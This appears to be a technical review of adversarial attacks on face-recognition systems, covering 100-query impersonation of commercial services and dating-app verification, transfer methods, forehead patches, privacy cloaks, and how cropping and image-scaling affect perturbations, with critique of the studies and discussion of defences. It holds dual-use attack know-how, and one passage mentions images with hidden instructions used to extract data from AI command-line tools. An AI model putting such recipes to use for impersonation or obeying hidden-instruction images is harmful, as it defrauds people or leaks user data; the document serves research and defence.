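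Making ten thousand queries is feasible with a developer account. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the rate limits of some commercial services. Microsoft's free tier allows 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours. An entry-level plan from Face++, another Chinese provider, allows three a second, so they would take under an hour. A login page that locks an account after a few failures would not allow that many attempts. The queries are also conspicuous because each is a slight variation on the last, and a provider can look for such series.

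### A hundred queries chosen in advance

A newer kind of attack fixes all its queries before it sees any answer, so they form no such trail. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes one. Networks such as ArcFace represent each face as a point on a sphere, which in ArcFace's case has 512 dimensions. The attack relies on the assumption that the points for faces with a common attribute, such as being male, contain a smaller sphere spanned by far fewer directions. If so, almost any mixture of those directions gives the embedding of another male face.

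If this is true, a woman's embedding has a nearest point on the male sphere. The expected squared cosine between a random point on a sphere in *d* dimensions and its nearest point on a smaller sphere spanned by *k* directions is *k*/*d*. With *k* at 100 and *d* at 512, the typical cosine is about 0.44, above the ArcFace threshold of 0.36. There should therefore be a man's face that the system accepts as the woman's, although no human would.

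The researchers tested the assumption by extracting the main directions from photographs that shared an attribute, mixing them, and turning the mixtures back into pictures, which kept the attribute. They conclude that the assumption is true, which is a strong claim to base on pictures for a handful of attributes. The attack's success is probably better evidence that the assumption holds well enough to exploit.

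To attack a service, they first make 100 synthetic faces, one for each direction, with an inverse model, a network that produces a face from an embedding. They submit each of these with a photograph of the target person and collect 100 confidence scores, which they convert into estimated cosines, *s*. Then they compute

$$\hat{y} = \frac{A^{\top} R^{-1} s}{\|A^{\top} R^{-1} s\|_2}$$

and have the inverse model draw the face for $\hat{y}$. The rows of *A* are the embeddings of the 100 faces on the attacker's own network. *R* holds the similarities that the target service assigns to the 100 faces among themselves, and corrects for the fact that the service arranges faces slightly differently.

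So the attacker needs the advertised 100 queries for each victim. He also fills *R* once for each service, which takes a score for every pair of the 100 faces, up to 10,000 in all. He could leave *R* out, but the attack would succeed less often. In one test on Amazon's face comparison service, it succeeded in 93.87% of cases with *R* and 69.33% without it at the default threshold of 0.8. At 0.99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the rates were 13.70% and 0.41%. On another set of photographs, CelebA-HQ, the full attack succeeded in 92% to 99.2% of cases at 0.8, depending on the attribute, and in 8.6% to 41% at 0.99.

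Kim and colleagues also tried the attack on dating apps, using their own selfies. They generated profile pictures that differed from the real person in attributes such as gender, uploaded them, and then passed the live face check with their own faces. Bumble and Badoo, which are known to use Amazon's service, gave the false profiles verification badges, and Tinder did so in some trials. The attack generates a new face rather than perturbing an existing photograph, so anyone comparing the picture with the real person would notice the mismatch at once.

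*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory at Hanyang University in South Korea, examines why a related 100-query attack fails when the system accepts only one stranger in a million. As run, the attack produced faces with an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the victim, and about 0.2% of them passed. The researchers then removed the sources of error one after another. Full knowledge of the target network raised the average to 0.46, and adding a perfect inverse model raised it to 0.53. Adding the best possible choice of 100 directions raised it to 0.64, and more than 97% of the faces would have passed.

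The improved attack addresses each of these losses. With 100 score queries per victim, it succeeded in 92.8% of cases on Amazon's service at a threshold of 99 out of 100, and in 33% to 89% of cases on open-source networks at the one-in-a-million setting. The faces only have to match the victim and need not differ in any attribute, so an image may simply look like the victim. In that case, the attack recovers a likeness from the scores, and a human check would not stop it.

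These results also weaken the case for a stricter threshold, one of the defences that the 2025 paper suggests. Since the typical cosine is √(*k*/*d*), an attacker should need at least *d*τ² queries to pass a threshold τ. In 512 dimensions that is 67 queries at 0.36 and 103 at 0.448. But the formula assumes points spread evenly over the sphere, and real faces cluster. A hundred well-chosen directions gave an average cosine of 0.64, where the formula predicts 0.44. Adding noise to the scores or withholding them addresses the problem more directly. The researchers object that withholding scores may conflict with a right to explanation in European law, though that is their own reading, and a system can explain a refusal in other ways.

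An attacker can also query the target's recognition software through his own account. Many services disclose whose software they use, and anyone can buy access to it. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker could spend at most $100 on such an account to build a small set of faces suited to that software, and then try them on the target system. Within 5 to 30 login attempts, these faces got through more often than ordinary impostors did. Because the attacker builds the faces without querying the target system, that system's limits on failed logins apply only to the login attempts at the end.

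### Why perturbations fail to transfer, and what helps

Attacks can transfer between networks because networks trained on faces learn some of the same features. Transfer often fails because an iterative attack changes the image in whatever directions fool the surrogate fastest, and many of these depend on quirks of that network's training. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on its surrogate 100% of the time but transfers poorly to networks of a different design.

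This is the same overfitting that occurs in training when an engineer adjusts a network to fit too few images and the network memorises them. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead adjusts one image to fit a set of networks, usually just one. As in training, more variety reduces the overfitting.

The most direct way to make a perturbation work on a model the attacker cannot access is to use an ensemble. The attacker averages the loss over several surrogates, so a change to a pixel helps only if it improves the attack on them on average. However, good face networks are scarce, and each one added slows the attack. A less demanding approach is to vary the input. As Croft and colleagues recount, the input diversity method (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect under these changes, so the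 search moves towards more robust perturbations.

Input diversity has become a default setting in many attacks, but it does not always help. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of transfer attacks in general, varied only how often the attack resized the image. More resizing improved transfer from ordinary surrogates, but it often made transfer worse than no resizing when the surrogates had been trained on adversarial images to resist them.

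A third source of variety is the network's own parameters. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA). It trains one network design twice on a public set of faces, starting once from an already trained network's parameters and once from random numbers, and saves copies at intervals during training. The copies differ in their details, and the attack averages its loss over all of them.

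DPA also makes the surrogates fight back. At each step, the program adds a small disturbance to the intermediate outputs inside every copy, in the direction that undoes the attack's progress. If *ω* is such an output and *L* is the distance between the altered face and the target, the disturbance is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\omega L)$$

while the image itself moves in the direction that lowers *L*. An image that still gets close to the target under these conditions has some effect to spare when it meets an unfamiliar network.

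The researchers built their surrogates from MobileFace, a small face recognition network, and attacked other networks that they had not used to generate the altered images. They let each pixel value change by up to 10, ran the attack for 200 steps, and set each target's threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000. The table shows the percentage of impersonations that succeeded on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

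| Attack computed on MobileFace | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Four networks trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single surrogate | 5.3 | 73.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Single surrogate, random resizing (DI) | 18.4 | 97.3 | 32.9 | 19.4 |
| DPA, varied parameters only | 35.9 | 91.3 | 67.9 | 32.9 |
| DPA, with resisting surrogates | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 59.0 |

The gains are very large, but the comparison favours DPA. The rival methods each had one finished network to work with, whereas DPA trained many new ones on additional photographs. Zhou and colleagues also compared DPA with an earlier method that varies the parameters. That method reached only 4.8% on IR152, but it picks one copy at random for each step, whereas DPA averages over all of them. They also credit the copies saved partway through training, because success on FaceNet dropped from 67.9% to 33.6% without them. Removing those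 copies left an ensemble of only three, so the smaller ensemble may account for part of the drop.

The columns differ from each other at least as much as the rows. Images made with no special effort to improve transfer fooled IRSE50 in 73.4% of cases, while the same images fooled IR152 in 5.3%. IRSE50 evidently has much in common with MobileFace, so testing only on IRSE50 would make an attack that barely transfers appear to transfer very well. An average over several targets therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

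### Altering the face through a generator

The attacks above add a limited amount of noise to the pixels. A generative attack instead uses an image generator to change the face. The generator can alter the jaw line or add make-up and still produce an image that looks like a photograph. These changes can be far larger than a pixel limit would allow, and attackers hope that larger, more face-like changes will transfer better to the target model.

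*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that turns noise into pictures, as its generator. The attack compresses the source photograph into a latent, a smaller array of numbers that the generator works on, and adds some noise. The generator then removes the noise and fills in what was lost. Small matrices added to the generator steer this process. The attack trains a new set of them for each pair of source and target in 45 steps and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

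Three surrogate networks supply the gradient. For a surrogate *f*, with $e_s$ and $e_t$ as the embeddings of source and target, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_1\big[\tau - \cos(f(x_{adv}), e_t)\big]_+ + \lambda_2\big(1 - \cos(f(x_{adv}) - e_s,\; e_t - e_s)\big) + \lambda_3\big[\cos(f(x_{adv}), e_s) - m\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term falls until the face passes the threshold τ as the target. The second rewards movement along the straight line from source to target, and the third penalises any similarity to the source above a small margin *m*.

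Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average success rate of 84.86% over four networks and two sets of 1,000 faces, a modest advance on the 82.85% of DiffAIM, an earlier diffusion method. The rates were about 88% to 95% on IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace but 62.63% on FaceNet, where DiffAIM did slightly better. The thresholds let through one stranger in 100, ten times as many as in the tests of DPA, so the results are not comparable with DPA's.

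The paper is inconsistent about which target networks were unseen. One passage says that the surrogates change with the target, so that the attack on MobileFace, for instance, uses the other three networks. Elsewhere the paper lists IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace as the surrogates throughout, which would make the high rates on those three white-box results. FaceNet is the only network that every passage treats as unseen, so its rate of 62.63% is the safer figure for transfer.

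Generators did not always beat noise in this comparison. P3-Mask, which adds noise to the pixels, averaged 69.58%, higher than two make-up methods and Adv-Diffusion, an earlier diffusion attack that averaged 57.14%.

#### Whether the result still shows the same person

If the generator has simply drawn the target's features onto the source face, the picture is an ordinary face swap, and the network has made no mistake.

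The figures in the DiffAttack paper do not show whether this has happened. Its images have a structural similarity of 0.961 with the originals, the highest of the six methods compared. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, another standard measure, is second to last at 24.54 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 15 per colour value. A change of 8 in every value would give 30 decibels. The two measures can disagree if the changes are smooth, such as a shift in colour or lighting, because structural similarity mainly measures edges and texture. Both measures also cover the whole picture, so large changes in the face can have little effect on them if the background is unchanged. The third measure compares the altered images as a group with real photographs, so it would be just as good if every altered image showed a realistic face of a different person.

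The loss is another reason to doubt that the altered face still looks like the source. Ahmadieh and Karimian cap how far the image may move from the source in their statement of the problem, but nothing in the loss enforces a cap or rewards a likeness that a person would recognise. Only the starting latent and the limited amount of noise tie the image to the source. The third term of the loss pushes the face away from the source as the surrogates measure it. Surrogates and people rely partly on the same features, so a person would probably notice some of the change.

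The researchers describe the results as indistinguishable from genuine photographs, but a realistic image may no longer look like the source. They report no test with human viewers. A simple test would show people the altered face beside other photographs of the source and the target and ask which of them it is. The 84.86% measures only how often the image passes as the target, so we don't know how often people would still recognize the source in it.

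Some researchers build the same kind of tool for privacy. *Flux-Guard* (2026) uses diffusion models to make a person's photographs match somebody else. In its tests, the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun gave the false matches high average confidence scores. An average is a weak guide to how many images would pass a particular threshold, since a few very high scores can raise it.

### Patterns worn on the face

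An attacker who cannot edit the image file can still change what the camera sees. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues started this line of work in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. They computed the pattern using the gradient of a network they had full access to, and confined all changes to the frames. The pattern can be visible, because people expect glasses to have some pattern, but it has to work after printing and under changing light and head positions.

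Kaznacheev and colleagues make their forehead patch, which they call GaP, without using gradients. A program builds up a grey pattern piece by piece, keeping the additions that most reduce the similarity between the covered face and a clean photograph of the same person. It needs only similarity scores from ArcFace, about 10,000 according to the abstract and about 20,000 according to a later passage. The attacker can run ArcFace on his own computer, so no provider's query limits apply. He relies on transfer to fool other networks.

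When the researchers pasted the patch digitally onto photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, 80.7% of faces fell below ArcFace's threshold and 86.4% fell below FaceNet's, even though the patch was made for ArcFace. A baseline in the same paper explains most of this surprising result. When the researchers pasted a piece of another person's forehead over the same area, 68.2% of faces evaded FaceNet but only 5.7% evaded ArcFace. Covering the forehead is therefore often enough to evade FaceNet, and the patch's pattern adds about 18 percentage points. Against ArcFace, the pattern adds 75 points.

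In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by no more than 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper gives no figures for the same people wearing a plain patch, so readers cannot tell how much of FaceNet's failure was due to the pattern.

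A per-frame success rate also overstates how well an evasion attack works. If ArcFace gets two frames in three wrong, it still gets the third right, and a surveillance system that combines many frames may need only a few correct matches. The researchers do not report how often the wearer passes through without a single correct match, which is the figure that matters to him. They do acknowledge that the patch is conspicuous, and a guard would notice it. They also acknowledge that they checked physical transfer on only one other network. The test covers a person approaching the camera, so it does not show how well such patterns work from a distance.

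### Privacy cloaks

A privacy cloak is a perturbation that people add to their own photographs before posting them, to disrupt face recognition. Researchers at the University of Chicago released a free cloaking program called Fawkes in 2020, in response to Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from photographs it collected from the web. By May 2022 people had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times.

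Fawkes is a poisoning attack designed against a company that trains its recogniser on the collected photographs. The cloak changes each photograph so that the network learns to associate the person's name with the wrong features. When the company later submits an unaltered photograph, such as one from a street camera, it doesn't match what the network has learned for that name. A similar tool, LowKey, can be used against systems that only store embeddings in a gallery, because the embedding of the cloaked enrolment image is too far from that of a clean probe to match. LowKey's changes are much more noticeable than those of Fawkes, and their effect depends on the software that crops the face.

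The main argument for cloaks is that people lack alternatives. Those whose photographs end up in such a gallery were seldom asked, and may not know that it exists. A cloak needs no cooperation from the company and no new law, and the user only has to accept a slightly altered picture. Even a cloak that later fails can help someone by removing them from the results of searches run this year.

In practice, a cloak works less well when the collector also has uncloaked photographs of the same person, and most people have years of them online, many posted by friends. Users also can't tell when a cloak has failed, because they never see the search that finds their photograph, whereas someone trying to evade a checkpoint learns at once whether the attempt worked. They may therefore post more freely, trusting a protection that no longer works.

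The more serious objection to cloaking is that the collector can respond after the photograph is published. In the attacks described above, the attacker studies an existing system and can revise the image when the system changes. A person who publishes a cloaked photograph can't change the copy a collector has saved. The collector can keep the file for years and try every network that appears in the meantime, or clean the image before enrolling it. Because the cloaking tools are public, the collector can also make any number of cloaked photographs and train a network to recognize faces despite the cloaking.

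The DPA results suggest how much a change of network can weaken an attack. Images made with a single surrogate usually fooled IRSE50 but seldom fooled IR152 or the networks trained to resist attacks. These results concern impersonation, and evasion may well survive a change of network better. Stronger transfer methods narrow the gap for existing networks, but attackers cannot include future networks in their ensembles.

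The collector can exploit this just by upgrading its recogniser. Embeddings from different networks are not comparable, so each upgrade requires the company to recompute its whole gallery from the stored photographs. Every old cloak must then work against the new network, and a single failure is enough to make the person searchable again.

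## How cropping and resizing change a perturbation

Cropping and resizing change the perturbation as well as the face. Some perturbations reach the network at full strength, while others of the same size average out to zero.

### Resizing as a weighted average

To make each pixel of a resized image, the software averages some pixels of the original, usually giving the nearest ones the most weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, set this out for a single row of pixels *s*, which becomes a new row *d*:

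$$d_p = \sum_u w(p\beta - u)\, s_u$$

The scaling ratio β is the old width divided by the new one, so one step along the new row corresponds to β steps along the old row. The function *w*, called the kernel, gives each old pixel a weight that depends on its distance from the sampling point. Common software libraries resize an image's rows first, then its columns.

The formula only multiplies and adds, so resizing $x + \delta$ gives the resized face plus the resized perturbation, apart from rounding. We can therefore analyze the perturbation separately.

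Suppose the software halves a row of pixels by averaging each neighbouring pair. A perturbation of +8, −8, +8, −8 becomes 0, 0, so none of it reaches the network. A perturbation of +8, +8, −8, −8 becomes +8, −8 and keeps its full strength. Both have the same L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, so a perturbation budget set in any of these norms does not distinguish them.

A row of pixels can only represent patterns that take at least two pixels to repeat. When an image is shrunk to half its width, two new pixels cover four old ones, so any pattern that repeats faster than every four old pixels either disappears or turns into a different pattern. Averaging pixels also weakens random noise. If the software averages blocks of 4×4 pixels and each pixel has changed by 8 up or down at random, the average typically changes by only 2.

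An attacker who calculates the gradient through the resizing step can get a coarse pattern without planning for it. When the software resizes by plain averaging, all 16 pixels in a block affect the new pixel equally, so they have the same gradient. A signed step therefore moves them all in the same direction, and the resized image keeps the full change.

The four common interpolation methods differ in which pixels they use and how they weight them. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single pixel. Bilinear interpolation uses weights that fall linearly with distance, and bicubic interpolation uses a wider weighting curve that dips below zero. Area interpolation takes the plain average of all the pixels the new one covers.

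The next table shows how a perturbation of four neighbouring pixels changes when resizing merges them into one. It assumes that the nearest method copies the first pixel, that bilinear averages the middle two, and that bicubic weights the four pixels by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16.

| Perturbation of four pixels | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
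| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0, +8, +8, 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

A uniform change survives every resizing method. Nearest interpolation turns the alternating pattern into a uniform brightening. This is an example of aliasing, in which fine detail reappears as a coarse pattern that was not in the original. Bicubic interpolation can slightly strengthen a perturbation because some of its weights are negative, so the middle weights must add up to more than 1.

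Two systems that both use "bilinear" resizing can treat the same perturbation quite differently, because implementations vary between libraries. Quiring and colleagues inspected the code of three popular libraries and found that bilinear resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow uses two pixels in each direction no matter how much the image shrinks. When each side shrinks by a factor of 4, it therefore ignores three quarters of the pixels. Pillow widens the kernel as the image shrinks further, so every pixel contributes to the result. This widening is a form of antialiasing, which means smoothing an image before sampling it.

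### Where the perturbation enters

The effect of resizing also depends on which image the attacker perturbs and when. Experiments on face recognition cover four cases that are easy to confuse.

Attackers usually perturb a photograph from a phone or a website before it is reduced to the network's input size. If the face crop measures 448×448 pixels and the network takes 112×112, the attacker can alter 602,112 colour values, but the network receives only 37,632. With area interpolation, each value the network receives is the average of a 4×4 block, so the extra pixels give the attacker no extra control over the network's input.

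An attacker who alters a 28×28-pixel face in a surveillance frame before it is enlarged has only 2,352 colour values to change. Enlarging the face to 112×112 does not remove the changes. For example, when bilinear interpolation doubles the length of a row of two changes, +8 and −8, the row becomes +8, +4, −4, −8. But the attacker can't create any pattern finer than the original pixels.

The linear model that explains FGSM shows roughly how much resizing can weaken a perturbation. Suppose the software copies each pixel of a small image into a block of 16, so that all 16 have to change together. If the network responds to all of them in the same direction, the perturbation keeps its full effect. If the directions are random, about four fifths of the effect cancels out. Low resolution therefore protects a network more when it relies on fine detail, although a small face lacks that detail.

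An attacker who perturbs the image after enlargement sets all 37,632 input values directly, and no later averaging disturbs them. This requires access to the image between the resizing step and the network. A person standing in front of a camera doesn't have that access, and neither does someone who enlarges a small photograph, perturbs it and uploads it, if the system crops and resizes the upload again. An experiment that enlarges small faces and then attacks the network's input measures this case, and its success rate may be much higher than an attack on the small image could achieve.

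When the perturbation is in the enrolment image and the probe is clean, the software may reduce a large enrolment photograph and enlarge a small probe. The perturbation has to survive the reduction and then keep the stored embedding away from the embeddings of probes that the attacker has never seen. A person who cloaks their photographs is in this position, and the collector chooses the software that crops and resizes the photographs.

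### What a different face detector does

Croft and colleagues kept the ArcFace network the same and varied only the preprocessing. They perturbed 3,000 gallery photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of 1024×1024-pixel celebrity portraits, and used one unaltered photograph of each person as the probe.

The researchers ran the cloaking tool LowKey, the momentum attack MI-FGSM (which they call MIM) and TIP-IM. TIP-IM pushes an embedding away from the person's face and towards the faces of others, and randomly rotates and distorts the image at each step. LowKey already calculated its gradients through cropping and resizing, and the researchers changed the other two attacks to do the same.

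The researchers used each attack to produce one gallery for each of seven face detectors and one for each of four interpolation methods, 33 galleries in all. They then matched the galleries against clean probes, varying the recognition system's detector and interpolation method. They set each system's match threshold so that 5% of comparisons between different people would pass. The table shows the percentage of LowKey images that evaded a match.

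| Detector used by the attack | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLOv8 | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 96 | 47 | 83 | 48 |
| MediaPipe | 57 | 22 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 85 | 54 |
| YOLOv8 | 100 | 67 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 84 | 51 | 100 | 53 |
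| RetinaFace | 100 | 64 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

The columns are the detectors used by the recognition system. When the attack and the system used the same detector, LowKey always succeeded. When the attack used MediaPipe or Centerface and the system used OpenCV, its success rate fell to 22%. The lowest success rates for MI-FGSM and TIP-IM were 31% and 51%, although TIP-IM could change each pixel by up to 12 instead of 8. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace draw similar boxes around a face, and attacks transferred between them almost perfectly.

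The low figures for OpenCV are partly due to its threshold. LowKey images made with Centerface had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original photographs under OpenCV's crops and 0.72 under Dlib's, yet 22% evaded a match with OpenCV and 80% with Dlib. The thresholds must therefore have differed, but Croft and colleagues do not list them. They also give no failure rate for unaltered photographs, so some of the successes with Dlib may be faces that the system would have missed anyway.

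Cosine similarities show the effect of the crop more directly than success rates. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average cosine similarity to the originals of −0.58 when the system also used MTCNN, 0.39 when it used OpenCV, and 0.56 when it used Dlib. A stricter threshold would let more of these images evade a match, so the drop in success is partly due to the lenient 5% setting.

#### Why a shifted crop does so much damage

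The one-dimensional example shows how a crop can undo a perturbation. The pattern +8, +8, −8, −8, repeated along a row, survives averaging in pairs. If the crop starts one pixel later, the pairs become +8, −8 and −8, +8, and both average to zero. A pattern twice as coarse, with four pixels of +8 followed by four of −8, averages to +8, 0, −8, 0 after the same shift, so half of the values keep their full strength.

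A crop box of a different size also changes the scale of the face, so the groups of pixels averaged during resizing line up with the perturbation's pattern in some places but not in others. Even a perturbation coarse enough to survive this reaches the network in the wrong place, because the attack computed a change for each position in the network's input and the eyes or mouth may now be somewhere else. Croft and colleagues mapped the regions on which ArcFace relied most and found that these also moved when the crop changed.

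The overlap between two detectors' boxes only weakly predicts how much effectiveness an attack will lose. For perturbations made with Centerface, overlap explained about 15% of the variation in that loss.

The perturbation itself can also move the face box. In most of their tests, Croft and colleagues reused the box from the unaltered photograph, but a real system would run its detector on the perturbed one. When they ran MTCNN on the perturbed photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Sliding a box sideways by three or four pixels, on the 112-pixel scale, would give the same overlap. With the new boxes, LowKey's average cosine similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30 and MI-FGSM's from −0.16 to 0. Both scores are still low enough to evade most thresholds, but the attack loses some strength even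 when the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

These results probably overstate the problem for systems that align faces, because Croft and colleagues left out the alignment step. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) responds to their study and finds that the usual five-point alignment largely absorbs the differences between detectors. It also finds that a shifted crop can help a perturbation computed over the whole image, although it harms one computed on the crop. The 78-point drop therefore applies to a system that resizes the detector's crop directly, not necessarily to other face recognisers.

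#### Why interpolation mattered so little

Changing the system's interpolation method had almost no effect. LowKey images made with area interpolation had average cosines between −0.48 and −0.59 with the originals, whichever of the four methods the system used. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* also reports that the method is unimportant if the crop and scale stay the same.

This is mostly because an attack that calculates its gradients through a smooth resizing method tends to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction, and every method preserves such a change, as the first row of the interpolation table shows. Croft and colleagues also applied antialiasing where it was relevant, which makes bilinear and bicubic interpolation behave more like area interpolation. Their results do not cover the fixed, narrow kernels that Quiring and colleagues found in OpenCV and TensorFlow.

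In one large exception, MI-FGSM almost failed when the attack used nearest interpolation. The altered photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the originals when the system also used nearest, and 0.99 when it used any of the other three methods. When the attack used any other method, MI-FGSM brought the cosine similarity below zero.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one pixel from each block, so the other pixels have a gradient of zero and MI-FGSM doesn't change them. If another resizing method then averages an isolated change of 8 with its unchanged neighbours, the change nearly disappears. LowKey avoids this by also attacking a blurred copy of the image, which spreads the gradient to nearby pixels. TIP-IM's random rotations have a similar effect because they change which pixels the software copies.

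This explains the 0.99 but not the 0.87, because a system that uses nearest interpolation should copy exactly the pixels the attack changed. Something may have disturbed them between the attack and the test, such as a slightly different sampling grid or a lossy file format. Croft and colleagues do not discuss the exception, and they conclude that interpolation has no significant effect. That holds for the method the system uses, but an attacker should avoid nearest interpolation.

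#### A signal-to-noise ratio that does not fit

Croft and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 12.5 decibels for their altered images. For images with values from 0 to 255, the ratio depends on the typical change *r*, the root of the mean squared change:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

A peak signal-to-noise ratio of 12.5 decibels means that pixel values typically change by about 60 on a scale of 0 to 255. But the stated cap for LowKey and MI-FGSM is 8, which would give a ratio of at least 30 decibels, and TIP-IM's cap of 12 would give at least 26.5.

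Leaving out the cap would not explain the difference. Each step is 1.5 times the cap divided by the number of steps, so even without the cap, no value could move by more than 12 in LowKey and MI-FGSM or 18 in TIP-IM. Changing every value by 18 would still give a ratio of 23 decibels. Either the reported ratio or the stated settings must be wrong. If the changes were around 60, anyone would notice them, and the success rates would not apply to subtle perturbations. The comparison between detectors is less affected, since each attack used the same settings throughout.

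#### Optimising over many crops

The researchers' remedy is to compute each step of the attack on several versions of the image. If $A'_i$ is one way of cropping or resizing, the attack uses the average loss

$$L_{\text{ensemble}}(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x', A'_i)$$

with *N* set to 9. Five versions use crops from different, randomly chosen detectors. The other four resize the image by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, each with a randomly chosen interpolation method. As with an ensemble of surrogate networks, averaging favours changes that work in many of the versions.

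The researchers tested the remedy on attacks that had used only MTCNN. Against a system with OpenCV's detector, LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90%, MI-FGSM's from 69% to 89%, and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%. Against the other detectors, the attacks already succeeded at least 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Croft and colleagues report a gain of up to 27%, though the largest rise in their table of success rates is 24 percentage points.

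The remedy weakens the attack on the detector it was originally made for. With MTCNN, LowKey's average cosine similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17, although every image still evaded a match. Each step also requires computing the loss for nine versions of the image instead of one.

The test doesn't show how well the remedy would work against an unfamiliar detector. The attack took its crops from DeepFace, the software collection that also supplied the seven detectors in the tests, so it may have been optimised against the same detector it was later tested on. A fairer test would leave one detector out of the attack and use it only in the target system. Averaging over crops should still help in that test, but the gain might be smaller.

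Resizing can also weaken the perturbations that people use to try to keep their photographs out of training sets. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) describes perturbations that researchers create and test at a single resolution, and attributes this weakness to the steps a collector uses to extract faces.

### Images that change when reduced

An attacker can also target the resizing step itself. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made images that show one thing at full size and another when reduced. In one example, a 672×224-pixel picture of a sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when Caffe, a neural-network framework, reduces it to 224×224 pixels. The classifier correctly labels the reduced picture as a wolf, so the attack has not fooled the network.

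To construct such an image, the attacker starts with a large picture *S*, which people should see, and a small picture *T*, which the network should receive. The attack then looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S + \Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here ε limits the difference between the reduced image and *T*. The recognition network doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial perturbation.

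It works because some resizing methods ignore most of the image. For a kernel σ pixels wide, Quiring and colleagues show that the share *r* of pixels used has an upper limit:

$$r \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Nearest interpolation has a σ of 1. When it reduces a photograph from 1,120×1,120 to 112×112 pixels, it uses only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker could replace those 12,544 scattered pixels with a complete picture of another person and leave the other 99% unchanged. Unlike a perturbation with an L-infinity cap, this attack can change individual pixels by any amount, because the changed pixels are too sparse for people to make out the picture they form.

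Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to identify what they saw in such images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the scaling ratio was above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted them, because the wider kernels meant the attack had to change too many pixels.

Hiding the resizing method from the attacker did not help much. Most services choose from the same few methods and sizes, so Xiao and colleagues found the right combination by trial and error. Their images fooled services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, and Baidu's classifier labelled one of the sheep a "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The technique still worked years later, when Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) described using images with hidden instructions to extract data from Google's Gemini command-line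 tool and other AI products.

Those tests did not target face recognition, where cropping would make the attack harder. If the system resizes the face crop instead of the whole photograph, the attacker has to predict the crop's exact position and size. If the crop shifts by one pixel, nearest-neighbor interpolation copies different pixels and misses the hidden face. A system that shrinks the whole photograph before looking for a face would not have this protection.

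#### Interpolation that uses every pixel

Area interpolation removes the weakness because it weights every pixel equally. At a ratio of 4, an attacker who wants to raise a new pixel by 100 must raise the total of 16 old pixels by 1,600. The attacker must raise all 16 by an average of 100, or at least seven of them by nearly the full brightness range. Either change leaves the second picture visible in the first.

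Quiring and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks designed for area interpolation. The attacks always produced the intended small picture, but they largely overwrote the original, with average PSNRs of 8.6 and 6.7 decibels for the two versions. When the attacker chose a large picture that already resembled the hidden one, the PSNRs rose only to 16 and 12 decibels, and the hidden picture was still visible every time.

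Quiring and colleagues propose a median filter for systems that need to keep another interpolation method. The filter replaces each pixel that the method would use with the median of the neighbouring pixels that it would not use. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median. Against the original attacks, the filter blocked every hidden picture and restored the correct prediction for at least 99.6% of the images.

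The median filter took much less time than running the classifier, and *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing reduces performance by a couple of percent. But these defences only stop an attacker from hiding large changes in a few pixels. LowKey's results show that a perturbation that makes the same small change to a whole block of pixels still survives area interpolation.

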